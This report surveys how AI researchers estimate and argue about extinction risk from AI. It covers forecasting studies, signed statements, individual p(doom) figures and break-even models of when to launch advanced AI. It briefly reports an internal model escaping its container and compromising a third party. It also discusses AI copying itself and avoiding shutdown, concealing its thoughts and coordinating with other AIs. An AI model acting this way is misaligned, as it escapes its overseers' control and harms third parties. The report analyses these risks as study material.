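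Misunderstanding doesn't explain this result well. At the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and their summaries of the other side's case closely matched what that side had written. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach, but the result is still strong evidence that a person can know the arguments well and remain unconvinced. Unfamiliarity may still keep concern low among typical AI researchers, who have spent far less than 80 hours on the subject.

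How existential catastrophe was defined explains only part of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues counted an event as existential if humanity went extinct, or if its population stayed below a million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition excludes a world in which AI permanently ruled over billions of people. But the gap remained when participants forecast the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, with the two groups' medians at 32% and 1%.

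Scholars in other fields also rarely convert each other in such projects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% gave more complicated answers.

### Questions that would change their minds

Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and tested the most promising. Participants estimated how likely each of these events was and what their forecast would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated what the forecast should be if it did not happen.

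For example, a concerned participant with the alias Riley gave catastrophe a 30% chance. Riley saw a 20% chance that at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their own estimates by 2030, and would then lower the forecast to 15%. If *C* is the event and *U* is the catastrophe, the forecast without the event is:

*P*(*U* | not *C*) = (*P*(*U*) − *P*(*C*) × *P*(*U* | *C*)) / (1 − *P*(*C*)) = (0.30 − 0.20 × 0.15) / 0.80 ≈ 34%

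Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by how much the answer would change a forecast on average, weighting each possible answer by how likely it was. An event that would change forecasts a lot can therefore rank low if forecasters think it unlikely. For example, the median sceptic's forecast would rise to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events, but sceptics gave this only about a 0.2% chance.

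Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would be greatly reassured if the safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, but the median sceptic would not react at all. Sceptics would pay much more attention if superforecasters became more worried. The reason may simply be that people trust their colleagues to notice important evidence. But the disagreement is harder to resolve because the two groups trust different people.

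The question most likely to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if an organisation reached that conclusion. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, mostly because concerned participants would lower their forecasts if METR found no such abilities.

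Field describes a July 2026 incident in which an internal OpenAI model broke out of its container and compromised a third party without human oversight. The incident resembles the practical demonstrations that sceptics said would worry them, but it does not show all three abilities in the METR question.

Much of the AI progress that makes headlines would hardly change either group's forecasts. The groups gave AI a 10% to 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030. If it did, the median risk forecasts would be 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics, close to their existing forecasts. Faster US economic growth by 2030 would not change the median member's forecast in either group.

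Very confident sceptics can't expect any single piece of news to move them far, which partly explains why no near-term question did better. Someone with consistent forecasts who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising that forecast to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

### Different expectations for the long run

The groups disagreed much more about the years after 2030. Both thought AI would almost certainly outperform people at most mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow.

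| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds people at over 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| Severe harm from AI before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Severe harm from AI, 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Severe harm from AI, 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Severe harm from AI at any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
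| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

"Severe harm" here means extinction, the loss of half the population, or a large fall in human well-being. The two groups gave it similar probabilities over a thousand years, but the concerned group expected nearly all of the danger this century, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. The groups therefore disagree partly about when the danger will come, although the similarity in their totals depends on counting outcomes much milder than extinction.

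Sceptics gave several reasons for expecting centuries to pass between very capable AI and AI that runs the world. Some important tasks might still need people, as the slow arrival of self-driving cars suggests. Robots might lag far behind software. Governments might restrict powerful systems, or companies might find them too expensive to use. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

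The groups also disagreed about whether an AI system would have reason to remove humans. Concerned participants argued that almost any ambitious goal would give it one, because humans could threaten it or because it could use their resources. Sceptics replied that nobody had ever demonstrated this, and that an AI indifferent to people might leave them alone. One pointed out that people dislike cockroaches but have never tried to kill them all.

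Participants sometimes agreed about an event but disagreed about what it would mean. Across both groups, ten thought that economic growth above 15% would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would have no effect. Such growth could be a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful, or that people had learned to control it.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, classifies the premises of arguments about AI risk as definitional, factual, causal or moral. Rosenberg's participants shared a definition of catastrophe and largely agreed that very capable AI was coming. Their remaining disagreements were mostly causal, such as whether intelligence leads to dangerous goals and whether people could stop a system with such goals.

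Rosenberg and colleagues trace these disagreements partly to different starting assumptions. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants began from the observation that many other species died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. Neither starting point is obviously right for AI, and there is no record of past cases that could show which works better.

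Because the organisers chose participants for their opposing views, the project can't show how common either set of assumptions is among AI researchers. Most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters, so their reasons may also differ from those of a sceptical computer scientist. Several sceptics still said their own risk estimates were worryingly high, and one considered even a 1% risk high.

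## Public statements by researchers at frontier companies

Studies of AI researchers include very few people from frontier companies. Field and colleagues interviewed seven, and the LEAP panel began with 20 from five large companies. Most of what outsiders know about these employees' views comes from letters the employees have signed and estimates they have given in public.

### The 2023 sentence on extinction

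On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement. The signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers verified signers by e-mail or personal contact, and Meta's leaders had not signed.

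The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the short statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. A fact is common knowledge when people know it and also know that everyone else does. A researcher who privately worries about extinction, but expects colleagues to laugh, can see from the list which famous people share the concern, which an anonymous survey can't show. Seeing those names also encourages others to sign, so the signatures are not independent judgments.

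Those who signed the sentence accepted that AI could cause extinction and that preventing it deserves high priority, but they did not endorse any probability, date or policy. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% could sign it, as could someone who puts it at 0.1% and thinks even that is too high. Lila Ibrahim signed as Google DeepMind's chief operating officer and is now its chief AI readiness officer. When Fortune (2026) asked her how likely extinction was, she answered "It's not zero" and said that anything more would be guessing.

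The signers compared only the priority that AI extinction risk and nuclear war deserve, but the press release's headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", compared the size of the two dangers.

### Pacing the Frontier

The second joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on 28 July 2026, and only employees of frontier companies signed it. It lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The list kept growing. Nolan (2026) gave a higher count the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Fortune later reported more than 1,300.

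The signers write that AI could help create "a dramatically better future". They warn that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could soon grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Their statement does not use the word "extinction". Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signers want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

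A signer is asking for the option to slow down, which is different from asking companies to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Some of them seem to want more than the option, though. The page counts 76 personal comments, and those on display give quite different reasons:

- Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow it.
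- Christian Ryan of Anthropic, writing as a foreign national, thought that the liberties and prosperity of the free world depend on an effort supported by the US.
- Laura Weidinger of Google began with a condition, "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity", and worried about governance and the public interest.
- John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

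Gao fears for human survival, but Weidinger's comment doesn't express the same fear, so it would be a mistake to count all 1,171 signers as people who expect a catastrophe.

The 1,171 signatures can't be converted into a percentage unless we know how many people had the chance to sign. They would represent 39% of 3,000 employees, but less than 4% of 30,000. Even an accurate percentage wouldn't show how many employees agreed with the statement, because some may have thought the request was too weak, others may have thought it was hype, and others may not have opened the email. Social pressure could also have encouraged or discouraged signing. At Anthropic, where the chief executive and several co-founders signed, refusing may have felt more awkward than signing.

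Amodei, Schulman, Anca Dragan, Dawn Song and Wojciech Zaremba signed both lists, so adding the totals would count some people twice. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 list, but its AI chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the 2026 one. That may reflect new staff or milder wording rather than a change of mind.

The signatures give a minimum for how many people at these companies think AI development might get out of control. More than a thousand said this publicly, including some who lead the research, so the view is not limited to outsiders or a few eccentrics.

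### Personal estimates from autumn 2026

Signed statements contain no probabilities, so probability estimates have to come from individuals. Many recent estimates followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. Leong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* that Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic leading work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

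In his best-known sentence, Coxon wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quoted Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing very capable systems and wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Both were in a position to hear what colleagues think, but neither said how many held these views. Evan Hubinger gave a number of his own in a reply to Coxon.

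| Speaker | Post | Event | Probability | Period | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment Science lead, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Above 10% | "Within the next decade" | 8 September |
| Alex Turner | Former research scientist, Google DeepMind | AI takeover | About one in three | Not stated | 14 September |
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Human extinction from AI | At least 10% | Not reported | 29 September |
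| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution; formerly at OpenAI and DeepMind | "We all die" because of smarter-than-human AI | About 50% | None attached to the figure | 3 October |
| Alex Turner | As above | AI kills humanity | One in three | Ten years | 23 October |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI board member and its former alignment chief | AI takeover | "High risk" | Three years | November |
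| Yann LeCun | Founder of AMI Labs; formerly at Meta | "Doom" | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Not reported | Quoted in September |

The sources for the table vary in quality. Hubinger and Irving published their figures themselves, Hubinger in a post and Irving in the essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). Nanda gave his in a video for Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post quotes only two of his words, "ridiculously high", so the details of the event are the reporter's paraphrase.

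Turner's later figure comes from a recording of a summit in India, described in EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*. He called the figure an intuitive judgment rather than the output of a model, and added, "It depends on what we do next". According to Forbes Australia, Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

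Turner appears twice because he used the same number for two different events. In September he gave one in three as the chance of a takeover, with no end date, and in October as the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, a much narrower event. Both estimates can be right only if nearly every takeover would happen by 2036 and leave no survivors. He may believe that, or he may have become more worried in between, but most likely he used "one in three" as a rough expression of serious alarm and did not adjust it for the question.

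### Why the estimates have no meaningful average

The four people who gave a probability of everyone dying said 10%, 10%, 50% and 33%, an average of about 26%. That average is not meaningful, though a journalist could easily report it as the view of AI insiders.

Hubinger's and Nanda's figures are minimums, so "above 10%" might mean 11% or 40%. Hubinger and Turner were talking about the next ten years, while Nanda's and Irving's figures have no end date and would include a catastrophe in 2090. If the risk were the same every year, Turner's figure would mean about a 4% risk each year and Hubinger's at least 1%, but figures without an end date can't be converted this way.

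Christiano can't be included because he gave no number, and a takeover need not kill everyone. According to Axios, he wrote in September that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without better alignment methods, and that "most people could die" as a result. His claim about control is conditional, and his claim about deaths is weaker. Leaving him out would remove someone who is clearly very worried, but the analyst would have to invent any number assigned to him.

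LeCun's view presents the same difficulty at the low end. He gave no percentage, and entering his view as 0% would lower the average from 26% to 21%.

The larger problem, which better conversions would not solve, is that the table has no sampling frame. It lists prominent opinions from people who were included because they spoke publicly. Palisade collected testimonies for a project meant to help worried insiders reach the public, and news outlets then picked the most striking ones. An employee who puts the risk at 0.5% has little reason to record a video about it, and few editors would run the story.

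### How "the next decade" became "by 2030"

A news article can misstate even a clearly worded estimate that it also quotes correctly. Shendruk quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" accurately but then restated it as "by 2030", probably through confusion with Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade", which appeared in the same news stories.

The slip matters because it puts the same risk into a shorter period. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years from September 2026, about 4% would fall before the end of 2030, so Shendruk's version would more than double the risk over those years. Hubinger may not think the risk is evenly spread, but only he could say how much of it he expects by 2030.

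A similar figure soon appeared in the headline of the Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), which asked whether it was still worth paying into a pension. The headline of Williamson's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'* (2026) makes the opposite error by attributing the longer period to Coxon, although the article quotes the shorter one.

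The event that a probability refers to can also change when people repeat the figure. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. UnHerd (2026) reported that the case for the bill included a claim that the heads of AI companies put the chance that AI "ends all human life" at 10–25%.

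### Researchers who reject the number or the risk

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes LeCun as saying that any estimate of p(doom) is a wild guess and that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These claims are compatible, since a person can be confident that one event is less likely than another without knowing the probability of either. But the comparison needs support, just as a percentage would.

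Whether other forecasters agree with LeCun depends on whether "doom" means catastrophe or extinction. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also ranked nuclear weapons above AI as a cause of catastrophe, though by a much smaller margin than he did, but they ranked AI higher as a cause of extinction. It isn't clear which LeCun meant, so he would have to clarify his remark before it could be used as evidence about extinction.

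Other critics object to any such estimate, high or low. Shendruk quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches about extinction better than anyone else's. Shendruk adds that the public has to trust a famous researcher's estimate on reputation because there is no method to examine.

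Philip Ball goes further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators and that most of their predictions have been wrong. But in Benjamin Todd's comparison of recent forecasts about AI's abilities, company leaders made the most accurate ones. There is no record to check for predictions about extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower objection still holds.

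In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball also describes extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. The companies have helped to spread it, but academics in the 2023 survey of conference authors gave the same median estimate of the risk, 5%, as respondents from industry. Belief in the risk is therefore not confined to people with a commercial interest in AI.

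Some people who give estimates acknowledge that they are guesses. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that the chance was 10–20%, and said in the same interview that anyone who offers such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Irving also said his estimate was not precise, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of his essay.

### False precision and vague words

The complaint about false precision is mostly about how people interpret a number after someone states it. Inside a company, as Axios put it, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The public hears something like a measured failure rate, such as a one-in-ten chance that an aircraft will crash, which almost no passenger would accept.

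Replacing the numbers with words would make researchers' estimates even harder to compare. In September, Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). By November, he called the risk of a takeover "high". He may have become more worried, or he may have used different words for the same belief. Listeners could tell which if he had said 15% and then 40%, or 30% both times.

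People's descriptions of the risk can also mislead readers about whose estimate is higher. Lina Khan, the former US regulator, called herself an optimist while giving extinction perhaps a 15% chance. Nanda called a figure of at least 10% ridiculously high. Khan's estimate may well be higher than Nanda's, though their words alone suggest it is far lower.

Rough numbers are also useful for some decisions. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety while unsure how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This argument doesn't depend on whether the risk is 5% or 50%, but it does require the risk to be at least 0.1%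 and some reason to think that mathematicians could reduce it by that much.

Another approach is to examine how extinction could happen. Researchers writing in Scientific American doubted that forecasts of the risk, often between 0 and 10% by 2100, help policymakers. They instead proposed a hypothesis that, if disproved, would mean AI might pose a real extinction risk. Irving similarly lists four skills that an AI system would need to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning together with other AI systems. This list is more useful than the 50% figure for judging whether Irving is right, because people can test models for each skill and debate whether the four would be enough.

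The most defensible way to state a risk estimate is to give a range, specify the event, period and conditions it covers, and then explain the reasons. Hubinger's post came close to this by giving an event, a period and a minimum, but readers still misunderstood it.

### Why people speak, and why they keep quiet

Many people who saw Hubinger's post assumed it was a blunder or a sales technique. It came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and those who suspected a sales technique thought that describing a technology as dangerous enough to end the world implied it was powerful enough to be worth buying. But Hubinger also wrote in the post that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", an admission that could put investors off. Coxon accused both of his former employers of acting irresponsibly.

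Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weak evidence of sincerity, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Critics also suspect that the companies want regulation that would keep out smaller rivals, but the companies' lobbying is mixed evidence for this. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company that wanted rules of any kind would not have opposed these proposals, though it might still welcome rules that cost its competitors more. Bores himself was arguing that technology companies often say one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. That is a good reason to distrust corporate statements, but it shows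 little about what an individual researcher believes.

Sceptics can have financial interests too. LeCun founded and runs AMI Labs, an AI company, and strict limits on AI research could be costly for it. Readers who dismiss Hubinger's views because he works at Anthropic would have to dismiss LeCun's as well, and would lose many of the people who know the technology best. A financial interest is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't make a claim false.

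Fear of reprisal may keep some researchers from stating their opinions publicly. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear in private. Staff in the Palisade videos said that companies celebrate people who build new models more than those who urge caution. The AI Whistleblower Initiative has surveyed frontier company employees about what stops them from reporting concerns. Its founder, Karl Koch, discussed the survey in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. Unworried staff may also keep quiet, especially where the chief executive has publicly warned of disaster.

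Researchers who resign usually cite conscience, and leaving a well-paid job makes that explanation more believable. Readers still need to check what the person objected to. Turner left Google DeepMind after he tried and failed to get safeguards and Google signed a Pentagon contract without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). His departure is good evidence that he acts on his principles, but it doesn't show that he really thinks the risk of extinction is one in three.

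Researchers who stay at these companies may also have moral concerns. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes their position as a trap in which everyone believes the risk is real but nobody thinks they can stop alone. Irving doesn't accept this as an excuse, and told Reuters that companies are "overplaying the extent to which this is a pure coordination problem" and that anyone doing something very dangerous should just slow down.

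These motives would leave different traces:

| Alleged motive | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Publicity or share value | Staff give higher estimates in public than in anonymous surveys, and warnings cluster before share sales |
| Regulation that favours incumbents | Companies lobby for rules that burden smaller rivals more than themselves |
| Fear of reprisal | Estimates change when people answer anonymously or after they leave |
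| Conscience | People say the same thing before they join, in private and after they have sold their shares |

There is little evidence yet on whether working at a frontier company affects what researchers say publicly about AI risk. Christiano has held his views for a long time, which counts against the idea that he adopted them to promote a product. Irving and Turner, who have left the frontier companies, gave higher estimates of the risk than Hubinger and Nanda, who still work at them. Staff may be softening what they say, as Coxon claims, or the most worried people may be the ones who leave. Four people are too few to show which explanation is right, and Irving still has a professional interest in the subject because he now works for a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

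An anonymous survey of everyone at one frontier company would be more informative than another hundred public statements. Its response rate could be calculated, and it could repeat the extinction questions from the survey of conference authors word for word. The results would show whether concern rises with seniority, as Marks claims. If the same people answered again a year after leaving the company, their answers could also show whether their earlier estimates had depended on their employer.

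## How researchers weigh benefits against risks

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, and his company continues to develop AI. One of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate considered even a 1% risk high. Knowing a person's probability of catastrophe therefore isn't enough to tell whether they want anyone to build advanced AI, because that also depends on how much good they expect from it and how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

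Researchers also weigh alternatives, such as slowing development. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they would favour a slower pace, but worried about whether an international agreement to slow down was feasible. Both also expect enormous benefits if AI goes well.

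### Hopes of curing disease

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He thought this could eliminate most cancer, prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, and perhaps double the human lifespan. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. In April 2025 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that an end to disease was within reach, perhaps within a decade or so.

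Hassabis was counting from 2025, while Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI exists. Amodei's essay also describes a future in which things go well. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2040 could accept Amodei's prediction and still think Hassabis's is far too early.

Doubts about such predictions often concern what happens after a discovery. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) writes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could devise cures for all diseases. But he doubts that AI just short of human level would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments must pass long clinical trials and reach people around the world. Tuberculosis illustrates the LEAP panel's related point about poverty and weak health systems, since it still kills more than a million people a year although doctors have been able to cure it for decades.

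Amodei argues in his essay that clinical trials take so long partly because most new drugs have small effects, which are hard to detect, so very effective drugs could get through faster. That is plausible for a cancer drug that makes tumours disappear within weeks. The argument is weaker for ageing drugs, because researchers who want to show that a drug adds ten years to people's lives must either wait or rely on a substitute measure, such as a blood test.

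The LEAP panel's forecasts were more modest than either man's. The panel predicted that US life expectancy in 2100 would be only ten years higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress.

### The break-even risk

A simple rule shows how benefits and risks combine. Let *p* be the probability that building advanced AI kills everyone, *B* the benefit if it goes well, and *L* the loss if it goes badly, both compared with never building it. Going ahead has the better expected result if

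(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*

The expected benefit equals the expected loss when the probability of failure, *p*, is *B* / (*B* + *L*), where *B* is the gain from success and *L* is the loss from failure. This probability is the break-even risk. Suppose success would add ten years to the life of everyone now alive, and failure would take away the 40 years they each have left on average. The break-even risk is then 10 / (10 + 40), or 20%, because an 80% chance of gaining ten years and a 20% chance of losing 40 both average out to eight years.

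| Years gained if AI goes well | Years lost if it goes badly | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 20 | 40 | 33% |
| 1,360 | 40 | 97% |

The last two rows match cases in Bostrom's paper. His highest figure assumes that AI would give everyone the annual death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, for as long as they live. People would then live another 1,400 years on average instead of 40. By the table's figures, a researcher who puts the risk at 25% should go ahead if they expect 20 extra years of life, but not if they expect ten.

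The answer also depends on a person's age. To gain ten extra years of life, an 85-year-old with six years left could justify a risk of up to 63%, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left could justify only 14%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, at least if they care only about themselves. Many grandparents would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, though some grandchildren would want an earlier launch for their grandparents' sake.

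The 97% figure shows only when average life expectancy would rise, not whether the risk is worth taking. The average is the same whether there is a 97% chance that everyone dies or a certainty that 97% of people, chosen at random, die. Few people would agree to the second. Bostrom himself points out that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, so most people don't value all years of life equally.

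The figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one now. In some models, Bostrom reduces the value of future years by 3% for each year of waiting. With that discount, the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good, the break-even risk would be 72%.

### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. Suppose that without extinction, 100 people would be born for each person alive today, and each would live 80 years. The loss would then be 8,040 years of life per living person instead of 40. With a benefit of ten years, the break-even risk falls from 20% to about 0.12%, and it approaches zero as the number of future people grows. Whether to count people who may never exist is an ethical question, so researchers who agree on every fact about AI can still disagree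 about it.

Future people might benefit from AI too. If success also gave each of them ten more years, the break-even risk in the example would return to about 11%. But they could have nearly all of those benefits even if AI arrived 50 years later, so the benefits to them are a reason to build advanced AI eventually but hardly any reason to hurry.

Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people who already exist. In the version he posted to an online forum, he stresses that finding the best timeline overall would require considering other factors. His 2003 paper counted all future people and reached a very different result, that even a very long delay can be best if it makes extinction less likely.

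### How long to wait

Most people who worry about AI don't want to give it up forever, so the more useful comparison is between building it now and building it later. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people who could have benefited from it die in the meantime.

Bostrom's basic model of this trade-off assumes that safety work reduces the risk by the same proportion every year. If *p*₀ is the risk today, *r* the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, the best time to wait is

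*t* = (1 / *r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. With Bostrom's death rates of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400, the formula gives these waits:

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
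| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait is unnecessary when safety progress is very fast and usually pointless when it is very slow. Waits are longest when the starting risk is high and safety progress is slow but still worth waiting for.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19%. Waiting another year would cut the risk by roughly two more percentage points. But 2.5% of people in the model die each year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the deaths during the extra year would roughly cancel out the benefit of the lower risk.

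Bostrom's model overstates the case for hurrying because its annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for the near future. That rate is based on everyone having the same chance of dying each year, but most deaths come late in life. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. At a death rate of 0.8%, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk fell to about 6%. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the right threshold for a wait of ten years or more is between 6% and 19%.

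In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system capable of human-level work but before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the real system. In many of these cases, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which requires somebody who is able and willing to pause. Bostrom also says a pause could backfire, for example if development moved to less careful countries or into military programmes, or if computing power built up and caused a sudden jump when the pause ended.

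Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The paper favours developing AI quickly under many of its assumptions, but those assumptions leave out future generations, whom many people who worry about extinction care about most.

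### Wealth is worth less risk than health

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction. In his simplest model, a planner decides how many years to run an AI that makes everyone richer but could cause extinction in any year. In the main example, the AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Both the growth and the risk end when the planner switches it off.

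Jones assumes that people today value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. As they get richer, they have more to lose and need extra money less. The planner should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because 10% growth then only just makes up for a 1% risk of death. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

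| Value of each doubling of consumption | Years of running AI | Consumption at the end | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the previous doubling | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Half the previous doubling | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| A quarter of the previous doubling | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

The planners in the first two rows face the same technology and the same odds, but the first would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, while the second would accept no more than 4%. Under the second row's assumption, unlimited wealth would make life only one-sixth more valuable than it is now. The break-even rule gives a limit of 1 / (1 + 6), or about 14%, so no amount of wealth could justify a single gamble with a higher risk.

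Bostrom, summarising Jones's published version, notes that the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI also lowers death rates. People with plenty of money may have little use for more, but they would usually still want more healthy years. Researchers' claims about curing disease therefore matter more to the case for taking risks than their claims about economic growth.

The results of calculations like these depend on small technical choices as well as on values. Houlden's 2024 extension of Jones's model covers the option of pausing, but a coding error made its original results on pauses unreliable. Houlden added a correction in August 2025. With the new code, some pause is best in cases where the original results had not shown this because of the error.

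### When a rival may go first

Bostrom's basic model and Jones's model both assume a single decision-maker, but AI companies have competitors. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) analyses whether to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same choice. Conitzer argues that researchers still lack clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes.

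A rival can change whether a company should launch a dangerous AI. Suppose the break-even risk is 20%. A company that believes its own AI has a 25% chance of killing everyone should not launch it. But if the company is sure that a rival will otherwise launch a system with a 40% risk, and that only the first launch matters, then going first lowers the risk from 40% to 25%. Its staff could work hard to build such a system and still wish, without contradicting themselves, that nobody would build one.

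The argument that a careful company should build AI before its rivals do is dangerous because every company can believe it is the careful one. If two companies believe this, each will hurry to beat the other, which may make both systems less safe. An enforceable agreement would remove this reason to race, which is why people who favour slowing down can disagree about whether one company should do so alone.

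### What researchers say about the speed of AI

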